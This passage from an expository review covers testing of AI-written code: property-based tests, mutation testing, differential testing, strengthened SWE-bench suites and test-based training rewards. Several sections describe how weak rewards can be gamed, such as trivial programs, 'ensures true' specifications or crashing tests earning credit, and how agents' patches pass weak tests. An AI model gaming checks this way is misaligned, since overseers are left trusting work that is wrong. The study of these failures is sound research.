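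*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar difference in programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed a benchmark's unit tests failed a model-written property test. On MBPP+, between 3.6% and 7.4% of the programs that also passed the hidden tests failed a property test. Some of these failures may come from bad properties, but a manual audit found that 26% of property failures exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions.

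#### Invalid and trivial properties

Before counting detected faults, Tanaka and colleagues removed 7 of the 146 property tests (4.8%) and 48 of the 468 example tests (10.3%) because the tests themselves were wrong. The difference fits the argument that a property is easier to get right than an expected output, though the functions were short and simple. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues had earlier models write tests for functions in ten Python libraries. With the best model and prompt, about 41% of the tests ran without error and passed. According to Maaz and colleagues, the tests captured at most 21% of the properties in the documentation.

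A valid property can still be useless. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes model-written properties as often trivial, such as a check that a function returns the right type, or false. In *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026), models wrote more properties that ran when the prompt included two worked examples, but those properties did not detect more planted faults. For some contracts, including MerkleProofLib, every model and prompt produced properties that either did not run or detected no faults.

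### Searching existing software for bugs

An agent can write a property, run the test, investigate a failure and correct the property if the program turns out to be right. Maaz and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 as such an agent on 100 Python packages. The agent could test only properties stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code used it. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

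The researchers examined 50 reports and judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs, and 16 of those to be worth reporting to the maintainers. They drew the 50 from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 reports is probably lower. Under a stricter ranking, 18 of the top 21 reports were valid. One bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that draws from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned a negative number. The NumPy developers accepted a fix.

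Some properties the agent inferred were not part of the specification. It assumed that a function for the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and reported that the function returned other days for the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendar systems differ, though they agreed that it was confusing. An agent that infers a property from a function's name or documentation can't always tell a bug from an unusual design decision.

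In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried the same agent on harder targets, mostly with the newer Claude Opus 5. They chose two programs from each of five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that serve language models. To test many of these programs, the agent had to generate valid database queries, configuration files or C++ code.

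The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that others had filed after the model's training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected 3 and had not yet responded to 68. The confirmed bugs came from all ten programs. In the database ArangoDB, for example, a function that replaces text returned null when it received an empty string. The agent's test caught this by comparing the function with Python's `replace`.

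Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 were about wrong results, which a tool like Opad could not have detected.

Before any bugs were reported, an AI agent discarded likely false alarms and the researchers reproduced each bug that remained. The low number of rejections therefore does not measure how reliable the agent's tests are. In a sample of 30 unfiltered test failures from a separate run, 9 (30%) were real faults. For a simpler tool that does not run its own tests, 4 of 30 (13%) were real.

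The agent's own filtering can also hide real bugs. While testing a PyTorch function, the agent found and reported a failure. But its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure, so anyone who ran only that test would see it pass.

Some documented behaviour is also hard to observe. The manual for the job scheduler cronie explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but the program does not print how it classified a line. Because cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, the agent wrote 1,000 and then added the line it wanted to test. Cronie would report an error only if it read that line as another setting. Naziri and colleagues point out that such a test depends on knowledge that the property does not contain.

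### Properties as a training reward

A reward based on properties needs no expected outputs, so training tasks can include inputs whose answers nobody has worked out. The computer can also draw new inputs for every group of attempts, so a program that stores the answers to a fixed set of tests would fail.

Generating new inputs does not make up for a weak property. If the reward for `dedupe` checks the order property on one random list with three different values, the sorted candidate earns the reward by chance a sixth of the time. This error is random, so testing more lists makes it rarer. If the reward checks only for duplicates and missing elements, the sorted candidate earns it every time, even on a million lists, which is the persistent kind of false acceptance that the previous section showed to be more harmful. Other weak properties reward programs that do not attempt the task, such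 as `return 0`, which satisfies the property that Fibonacci numbers are never negative.

Partial credit can reward a worse program more than a better one. Suppose each of the three `dedupe` properties is worth a third of the reward. On `[1, 2, 1]`, a program that removes only adjacent duplicates returns the list unchanged. It gets 1/3 because it keeps the same elements but fails the other two checks. A program that always returns the empty list gets 2/3, so training would favour it over a genuine attempt. Giving reward only when all three properties hold avoids this.

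A model that writes its own properties could also make them easy to satisfy. *SpecRL* (2026) describes this risk in training models to write formal specifications for existing programs. A specification such as `ensures true` places no constraint on a program, so a verifier accepts it. It could therefore score higher than a meaningful specification that the verifier cannot confirm. To prevent this, the researchers gave specifications like `ensures true` a reward of zero.

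*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) is one of the few published training experiments that use property tests as the reward. It trained Qwen3 32B to use 12 largely unfamiliar Python libraries. Software generated the tests from the libraries' type annotations and from assertions in their code. The tests checked, for instance, that an output had the right type and shape and stayed the same when the program ran again. A program that passed them earned 1.0 for execution, and one whose output only had the right type earned 0.7.

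Kadam then compared the outputs of passing programs with those of reference programs. The outputs matched in 95.4% of cases for tasks with a single library call, but in only 76.6% for full programs. A different output is not always wrong, but the gap suggests that properties based mainly on types leave more errors undetected as programs get longer.

The training still helped by a stricter measure. On 132 tasks from the libraries' tutorials, the untrained model matched the reference output 21.4% of the time. This rose to 43.6% after ordinary GRPO training with the execution reward, and to 51.8% with Kadam's full method, which also rewards concise code and builds up from simple tasks to complex ones. A model can therefore learn a good deal from properties that are far from a full specification. Kadam did not train a model on tests with expected outputs for comparison, so it is unclear whether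 such tests or properties make the better reward.

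## Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to a copy of a program and runs the tests on the changed copy, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected, or killed, the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and the programmer has a specific example of an error that the tests would miss.

### Four mutants of dedupe

This correct version of `dedupe` keeps a set of the elements it has already met:

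```python
def dedupe(xs):
    seen = set()
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The table lists four mutants and their results on the three original tests. The first test checks that `[1, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2]`.

| Change | Result for `[1, 1, 2]` | The three tests |
|---|---|---|
| `if x in seen` replaces `if x not in seen` | `[]` | fail |
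| `seen.add(x)` is missing | `[1, 1, 2]` | fail |
| `out.insert(0, x)` replaces `out.append(x)` | `[2, 1]` | fail |
| `return sorted(out)` replaces `return out` | `[1, 2]` | pass |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The surviving mutant shows that no test checks the order of the result. Coverage doesn't reveal this, because the first test alone runs every line of the program. Adding `assert dedupe([2, 1, 2]) == [2, 1]` raises the mutation score to 100%.

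A perfect score shows only that the tests catch these four mutants. The version from an earlier section, which compares each element only with the first element and the one just before it, passes all four tests but is wrong on `[3, 1, 2, 1]`.

The method also takes the original program as its standard, so tests written to detect mutants of a faulty program will protect its faults.

### Equivalent mutants

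Suppose a fifth mutant replaces `if x not in seen` with `if x not in out`. It runs more slowly on long lists, but `seen` and `out` always hold the same elements, so it returns the right answer every time. This is an equivalent mutant, one that behaves like the original on every permitted input. No test of the output can detect it, so the score should leave it out:

mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

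Without this correction, the four tests would score 4 out of 5, and no further test could raise the score. Rice's theorem implies that no program can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone has to examine the surviving mutants or accept an uncertain score. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 5% and 20% of mutants are equivalent.

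Equivalent mutants can also be useful. They are correct programs with different code, so a test that fails on one is rejecting correct work.

### Two assumptions

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out the reasoning behind the method in 1978. They assumed that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so real faults resemble small changes to a correct program. They also proposed a coupling effect, in which tests that detect small faults also detect most larger ones.

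Studies of code written by people provide reasonable evidence for coupling. Jefferson Offutt found in 1992 that, for a few small programs, tests that detected all mutants with one change also detected nearly all mutants with two. In 2014 René Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults in Java programs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the fault also detected mutants that the existing tests had missed. For the other 27%, the usual mutants did not show that such a test was needed.

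The first assumption looks weaker for patches written by AI agents. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), covered below, sorted 100 faulty patches by type of mistake. Of these, 47 had wrong logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. Only 7 had boundary or off-by-one errors, which mutations such as changing `<` to `<=` imitate.

### Mutants from rules and from language models

Traditional tools apply fixed rules. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 rules from three Python tools, including rules that replace `and` with `or`, make a condition always false or reverse a loop. Of the four `dedupe` mutants, only the inverted condition is on the list. No rule adds a call to `sorted`, because that would make no sense in most programs. A language model can write that mutant because it can infer from the specification that order matters and from the tests that none of them checks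 it.

Kiele and colleagues measured how much seeing the tests helps a model write mutants that evade them. On HumanEval and MBPP, a mutant succeeded if it passed the original tests but failed at least one of the larger set of EvalPlus tests. The rule-based tool mutmut produced 2,841 mutants for HumanEval, of which 4.4% succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one mutant for each of the 164 problems. It succeeded on 12.2% of them without the tests in its prompt and on 87.8% with them.

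Mutmut's mutants are still useful despite the low rate, because a tester who wants a mutation score needs some mutants that the tests detect. A set of mutants designed to evade the tests would give a score near zero by construction. Models that can see the tests are therefore better suited to finding gaps in the tests than to measuring how common those gaps are.

Some of Gemini's mutants passed even the larger EvalPlus tests, which are stricter than the original ones. One researcher examined all 65 of these mutants across the two benchmarks and judged that 9 were equivalent, 7 relied on ambiguous instructions, and 49 had real faults that the larger tests had missed. For example, one HumanEval problem involves counting how often a substring occurs, but no test uses an empty substring.

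A surviving mutant also makes a good prompt for writing a new test. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes ACH, a system that uses a model to plant privacy-related faults and then write tests for the ones that existing tests miss. Meta applied it to 10,795 Android classes, which yielded 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. ACH also uses a model to filter out equivalent mutants. The filter found 47% of them, and 79% of the mutants it flagged were equivalent. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 96% and 95%.

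Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, measured the benefit of this kind of feedback in a small experiment on four Python modules. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an initial set of tests for each module, then received the surviving mutants and wrote more tests, for up to four rounds. The new tests detected 78% of the survivors on average (95% confidence interval 59% to 94%). A limit on output length, which had silently cut off one model's replies, caused almost all of the large apparent advantage of another company's model in an earlier analysis.

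### SWE-ABS

Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Boxi Yu had earlier led the UTBoost study, which also used a model to write extra tests but did not aim them at particular mistakes. SWE-ABS treats the reference patch as the original program and works in five steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, then writes more tests, including unusual cases.
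2. It looks through its own tests for details that only the reference patch would share, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general.
3. Software finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
4. GPT-5 writes mutants of the reference patch, which are plausible wrong fixes that pass the developers' tests. Three model judgements, combined by majority vote, decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
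5. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test that the reference patch passes and the mutant fails. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 relaxes the test responsible.

The researchers then collected 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The strengthened test suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, while UTBoost's tests rejected 105. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro took first place with 65.4%, down from 77.4%.

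Mutants accounted for a minority of this effect. The tests from the first two steps lowered the agents' scores by 10.3 points on average. Adding coverage brought the drop to 11.3 points, and adding mutants brought it to 14.6. A model could therefore find most of the errors just by writing more tests with the reference patch in view. But the mutants did increase the number of tasks with at least one rejected patch, from 198 to 251.

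#### How many of the rejected patches are wrong

Some of the rejected patches concern how Django passes a password to PostgreSQL. The issue asked developers to pass it through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches do not. All 25 passed the original test because its password is already text. They fail the strengthened test, which uses other types, such as an integer. They are wrong only if Django permits numeric passwords, which the researchers assume.

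When people inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, they found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch, despite the two steps meant to prevent this. The researchers revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the count to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches. So 501 of the rejections, almost a quarter, depend on whether the researchers repaired those tests well.

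Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks and does not show what share of correct patches the tests rejected.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect check on SWE-ABS's rejections. In its audit, an AI agent examines each passing patch and writes tests for requirements in the task description that the patch may have missed. A rejection counts only if the reference patch passes the test and a second agent agrees that the task requires the behaviour. The researchers ran this audit and the SWE-ABS method on 2,931 passing attempts from three newer benchmarks. The audit rejected 1,265 attempts. SWE-ABS rejected 248, and the audit also rejected 50.4% of those. The other half could include correct work that failed over-specific tests and errors that the audit missed.

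The same audit rejected only 7.6% of 805 passing attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified. That model is newer than the agents in the SWE-ABS study, so the lower rate may partly reflect better patches. Even so, 19.8% is better evidence of how many patches fail stricter tests than of how many are wrong.

### PROBE

Li and colleagues built a similar system, PROBE, with a stronger safeguard against over-specific tests. It mutates the reference patch by applying the 32 rules and by prompting GPT-5 mini ten times for each task. After filters removed mutants that were likely equivalent to the reference patch, 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%) had at least one mutant that passed the developers' tests. Rule-based mutants survived in only 50 tasks, compared with 380 for the model's mutants.

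A weak test affects a score only if an agent writes a patch with a fault that the test misses, so this result does not mean that 77% of the tasks give misleading scores. Some agents do write such patches. For example, one Django issue required a change to the format that the function `escape()` produces. Another function, `urlize()`, converts that format back, so the reference patch updates both. TRAE updated only `escape()` and passed, because the developers' test never calls `urlize()`. PROBE had made a mutant with a fault in `urlize()` that passed the developers' test too, and the test PROBE wrote to detect this mutant also rejected TRAE's patch.

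The researchers looked at a sample of 77 tasks to see why mutants survived. In 56% of the tasks, the tests covered too few inputs, and in 17% the assertions were too weak. For example, a test for a Django class that divides results into pages should have checked that each item was a `Page` object. It converted each item to a plain list first, so it could pass even when the items were not `Page` objects.

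PROBE keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it and at least one surviving mutant fails it. The test must also pass on deliberate equivalent mutants, which are rewrites of the reference patch that behave the same but use, for instance, different variable names or a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop. A model then screens out tests that still seem tied to the implementation.

PROBE added 1,014 tests to 211 tasks and lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. This effect is smaller than in SWE-ABS, which could mean that PROBE wrongly rejects fewer patches or that it misses more errors. The rewrites catch tests that depend on how the code is written, but they cannot catch a test that requires a behaviour the issue leaves open, because every rewrite shares that behaviour with the reference patch.

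### Real patches in place of mutants

A mutation score measures how well tests reject incorrect programs, but not how reliably they accept correct ones. A test that fails every program would detect every mutant. Tests are usually also required to pass the original program, but this checks them against only one correct program. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore judge tests on both correct and incorrect patches by coding agents. For each of 619 tasks, they collected an average of 45 patches that passed the official tests and 89 that failed.

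GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall result. Its tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. On 9.21% of tasks, they reproduced the issue, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones, but they classified every patch correctly on only 5.5% of tasks.

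These numbers are low partly by design. The researchers removed tasks on which most models could easily reproduce the issue, and one mistake among about 134 patches is enough to fail a task. They also used the official tests to determine which patches count as correct. In a task for the web server Caddy, GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of a list of addresses, which the official tests check. It also required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests do not require. The issue mentions neither requirement, so the model lost credit for two guesses.

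The acceptance rate is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such tests as a filter or a training reward, but models can improve. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3 30B on examples of test writing, chosen by how well the resulting tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. After training, the share of tasks on which the model judged every patch correctly roughly tripled.

### Rewarding tests that detect wrong programs

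A model can also learn to write better tests through reinforcement learning, if its reward depends on which wrong programs its tests detect. Mohsin and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder 30B in this way. For each training issue, the model makes six attempts, and in each attempt it writes a patch and a test for it. Software then creates variants of the patch, some by fixed rules and some with a separate language model, and adds the patches from the other attempts. The task's own tests remove any of these that pass, which leaves n programs known to be wrong. If the model's test detects k of them, it earns

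V = k/n + b + h.

The bonus b is 0.5 if the test detects all n programs and 0 otherwise. The term h is −0.5 if the model's own patch is wrong and the test accepts it, −0.25 if the patch is right and the test rejects it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model has written the correct `dedupe` and the wrong programs are the four mutants in the first table. The three original tests detect three mutants, for a score of 3/4 = 0.75. With the test on `[2, 1, 2]` added, they detect all four, for a score of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Detecting the sorted version therefore adds 0.75, as much as detecting the other three together.

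A correct patch earns 3 points. The test reward V and two smaller rewards, one for where the model edits and one for reproducing the bug first, can together change the total by at most 2.6 points, so an attempt with a correct patch always scores higher than one with a wrong patch, however good the test is.

#### Credit for each assertion

A single reward for a whole test does not show which of its assertions were useful. Mohsin and colleagues therefore give each detected program one unit of credit, weighted by the type of fault, and split it equally among the assertions that detect it. With equal weights, the four `dedupe` assertions would share the credit like this:

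| Assertion | Mutants it detects | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| `[1, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2]` | All except the sorted version | 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 ≈ 1.33 |
| `[3]` gives `[3]` | Inverted condition | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| `[]` gives `[]` | None | 0 |
| `[2, 1, 2]` gives `[2, 1]` | All four | 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.33 |

During training, assertions with more credit get extra reinforcement if the attempt scored above its group's average and either the patch was correct or the test detected every wrong program. The empty-list assertion gets no credit because all four mutants handle an empty list correctly, although a programmer might reasonably want that test.

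A wrong program counts as detected only if an assertion fails. If crashes also counted, a test with a faulty import would seem to detect every wrong program. The trained model resolved 39.6% of issues when crashes counted and 43.0% when they did not.

#### Results

The next table compares different rewards, starting from the same model, on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues that the researchers kept out of training.

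| Reward | Issues resolved on one attempt | Correct patches among those the tests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct patches and detection of wrong programs | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with credit for each assertion | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding correct patches alone improved the tests only slightly. Rewarding detection made an accepted patch considerably more likely to be correct and somewhat improved the repairs. The median test had no assertions before this training and 11 afterwards.

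The experiment also provides evidence about the coupling effect. The trained model's tests detected 91% of mutants made with rules used in training, 84% of those made with other rules, and 79% of those written by a model not involved in training. They also detected 74% of the wrong repairs that independent systems had produced in normal use, up from 62% before reinforcement learning. Training on artificial faults therefore improved detection of real ones, but evaluating the tests only on mutants would have overstated how well they worked.

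The tests accepted 78% of correct alternative repairs. The credit for each assertion does not include a penalty for rejecting correct work. Adding that penalty in a separate run raised the acceptance rate to 84%.

The reward also doesn't cover bugs that a training task's own tests miss, because wrong variants that pass those tests are left out of the n programs. If a `dedupe` task came with only the three original tests, the sorted version would count as correct, and the model would get no reward for writing a test that rejected it.

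*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward for models that only write tests. The model writes tests one at a time and is rewarded only for mutants that no earlier test detected. A test that detects no new mutants incurs a penalty, which grows with the number of tests already written. On HumanEval+, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a mutation score of 74.0% with about six tests per problem. CodeRM-8B, a test-writing model of the same size, reached 45.5% with between seven and eight.

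MIST-RL makes its mutants with six types of fixed rule, such as swapping an arithmetic operator or changing a constant, none of which would add a call to `sorted`. For `dedupe`, the test on `[2, 1, 2]` could therefore catch no mutant that the first test missed, and the reward would penalise the model for writing it.

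## Differential testing

Mutation testing shows where a set of tests is weak, but someone still has to supply the right output for each new test. In differential testing, a second program supplies it. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and examines every disagreement.

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described the method after several years of testing C compilers at the computer company DIGITAL. A generator wrote random C programs, and several compilers compiled each one. If the compiled programs printed different results, or if a compiler crashed or ran forever, the test might have exposed a bug. Nobody had to work out what 500 lines of random C should print. Usable software rarely produces such exceptions, so a computer could run millions of tests and a person looked only at the few that did. Software first shrank each of those programs to a few lines,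 as Hypothesis does with a failing input. Shrinking one program could take 10,000 or more compilations.

A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. Most of the bugs McKeeman's team found were in the compilers used for comparison. How much a disagreement reveals depends on where the second program comes from. After a translation or a speed improvement, the original program can serve as a trusted reference, and PatchDiff used the developers' fix in the same way. Csmith's users had several independent compilers but no trusted one, so they could only check which compiler disagreed with the majority. Often no other program exists, and a tester can only compare a model's attempts with each other.

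### A slow reference for dedupe

A reference can be slow as long as it is easy to check by eye. This one compares each element with every earlier element:

```python
from itertools import product

def slow(xs):
    return [x for i, x in enumerate(xs) if x not in xs[:i]]

for n in range(5):
    for t in product([0, 1, 2], repeat=n):
        xs = list(t)
        if dedupe(xs) != slow(xs):
            print(xs, dedupe(xs), slow(xs))
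```

The loop tries all 121 lists of up to four elements chosen from 0, 1 and 2. The faulty candidate, `sorted(set(xs))`, disagrees with the reference on 68 of them, starting with `[1, 0]`. The version that compares each element only with the first and previous elements is harder to catch, because it is right on every list of up to three elements but fails on `[0, 1, 2, 1]`.

The result still depends on the choice of inputs. A version that stored only the last three distinct elements would pass all 121 comparisons, because none of these lists has more than three.

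### Programs that share a mistake

If both programs return the same wrong output, the test passes. For example, `slow` and the correct loop both return `[1]` for `[1, True]`, so comparing them would not reveal a problem if the user wanted to keep both elements.

Some engineers had proposed testing safety-critical software by writing it twice and assuming that an output was right whenever the two versions agreed. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its outputs with those of another program that they had tested heavily.

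Six programs never failed, and every program was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Some of these shared failures occurred because four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the task required comparisons of limited precision, and the cosine barely changes for angles near zero, so different angles could count as equal.

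Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) is large enough. Different agents made this mistake in different languages.

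When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for 56% of all the failures. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, which testers rely on to expose bugs, 72% did. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain it would have produced if the programs had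 failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

Two programs that fail on the same input may still return different wrong answers, and comparing them then exposes the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers match, using multiple-choice questions instead of code. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often, but Nogueira's group found that stronger models had more distinct patterns of failure. The studies measured different things on different tasks, so they don't settle whether better models will be more useful for checking each other's code.

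### Agreement among a model's own samples

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a single model to write both the programs and the tests. For each HumanEval problem, the model wrote 100 programs and up to 500 tests. *CodeT* grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests and scored each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they passed. It then chose a program from the group with the highest score.

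One problem asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests and scored 61 × 218 = 13,298. Another group of 30 programs, which wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold, passed 226 tests and scored 30 × 226 = 6,780. Some of those tests must have contained the same mistake. Counting programs as well as tests therefore led to the right choice. Across HumanEval, the method raised the accuracy of the model code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%.

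The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree, which fails when a problem is easy to misread. Another task refers to `sum(first index value, last index value)`, meaning the first value plus the last. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 4 × 138 = 552. Three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored only 3 × 158 = 474. On 53 of the 164 problems, a weaker model wrote a correct program but CodeT did not rank it first. Chen and colleagues attributed most of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem. Drawing more samples would not help if the model usually misreads the problem in the same way.

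*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses this kind of agreement to discard bad tests. If the programs and the tests reflect the same misunderstanding, this filter could miss it too.

### Differences that are not errors

A program can also be right when it disagrees with a correct reference. If the specification of `dedupe` allowed any order, all 68 disagreements in the example would be false alarms. The tester could avoid them by sorting both outputs before comparing them, which would still catch a missing element. But to do this, the tester has to know what the specification leaves open. Nogueira's group excluded six problems because each had several valid outputs.

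Undefined behaviour in C also causes disagreements that are not errors. Whenever two compilers disagreed, McKeeman's software ran the test again with added checks for operations such as shifting a number too far. If it found a violation, it discarded the test.

A disagreement can mean that the new program has fixed a bug in the old one. McKeeman notes that comparing a new compiler with the one it replaces flags every change, correct or not. The comparison is still useful to a company whose customers depend on the old behaviour.

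### Eleven C-to-Rust translators tested again

Differential testing ought to work well for translation, because the original program defines what the new one should do. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Eleven of them, including RustAssure, had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form. Hassnain retested all eleven and published the results in November.

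Fixed scripts generated almost all the inputs. For integers, they used the ends of the permitted range, powers of two and their neighbours, and some values in between. They ran command-line programs with single options and pairs of options, on files including empty, binary and very large ones. They called library functions in fixed sequences. After each run, the scripts compared every observable output, including return values, printed text, exit codes and written files.

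A disagreement counted only if the C program had well-defined behaviour on that input. The program had to run under both GCC and Clang without any memory-error or undefined-behaviour sanitizer reports. It also had to give the same result at three optimisation levels and with characters treated as either signed or unsigned. Hassnain excluded inputs that broke a documented condition of the original program.

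All eleven systems had released faulty translations. The study found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of the defects, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 cases, the Rust matched a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C, so these are errors only if the C is the specification.

The table gives the results for each system. A translation ranges from a short function to a whole program. The last column gives the share of planted bugs that Hassnain's own tests caught, for the eight systems with a reported rate.

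| System | Translations tested | Faulty | Faulty but accepted by the system's own check | Planted bugs caught by the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | at least 78% (integer functions), 60% (others) |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
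| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | no record | |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | no record | 91% |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | no record | |

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. In three other cases, it used such an input but compared only part of the output. For example, one of SACTOR's tests printed a failure message but returned the exit code for success, and the check read only the exit code.

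#### A check that could not fail

VERT also used a model checker, a tool that examines every input within set limits. One of the C programs it translated computes hexagonal numbers, n(2n − 1). The Rust translation instead adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n². For n = 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9, but the model checker passed the translation.

The checking script ran the Rust on the fixed value 12, then chose n from 0 and 1 for its copy of the C program. Execution never reached the assertion that compared the results, so the assertion could not fail (a vacuous pass). Execution did not reach the assertion in any of the 90 passes that VERT recorded with this model checker. Even if the script had given both programs the same n and reached the assertion, it would have missed this defect, because both formulas give 0 for n = 0 and 1 for n = 1.

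A developer can guard against vacuous passes by running the check on a translation known to be wrong and confirming that the check rejects it. This was reported for only one of the 34 surveyed systems.

#### What the re-test could have missed

Hassnain used mutation testing to measure what share of bugs the re-test could catch. It ranged from 20% for C2SaferRust to 91% for PtrTrans. Most of the bugs the re-test missed in C2SaferRust's translations were in code that never ran on the test inputs, so a translation from that system could have passed the re-test with many defects.

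The count of 160 is also approximate, because an AI assistant grouped the disagreements into defects and decided which to count. A person independently labelled 12 of the cases and decided differently on two. However, Hassnain confirmed every counted defect in the source code.

### When a reference can supply a reward

A reference is a good source of training rewards if people trust it, the specification determines its outputs, and a computer can generate valid inputs. Translation often meets these conditions. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends execution as the main reward for translation whenever tests can compare the programs' behaviour. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a reward to train a model. It checks that the Rust compiles, then runs tests derived from the original C and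 bases the reward on the share that pass. A second reward rates the model's reasoning.

Giving partial credit is risky here too. On the 121 short lists, `sorted(set(xs))` matches the reference 53 times, so it would get a reward of 0.44 if the reward were the share of matching outputs. The tests must also leave out inputs on which the C has undefined behaviour, or training will penalise correct Rust for differing from whatever the C compiler happened to produce.

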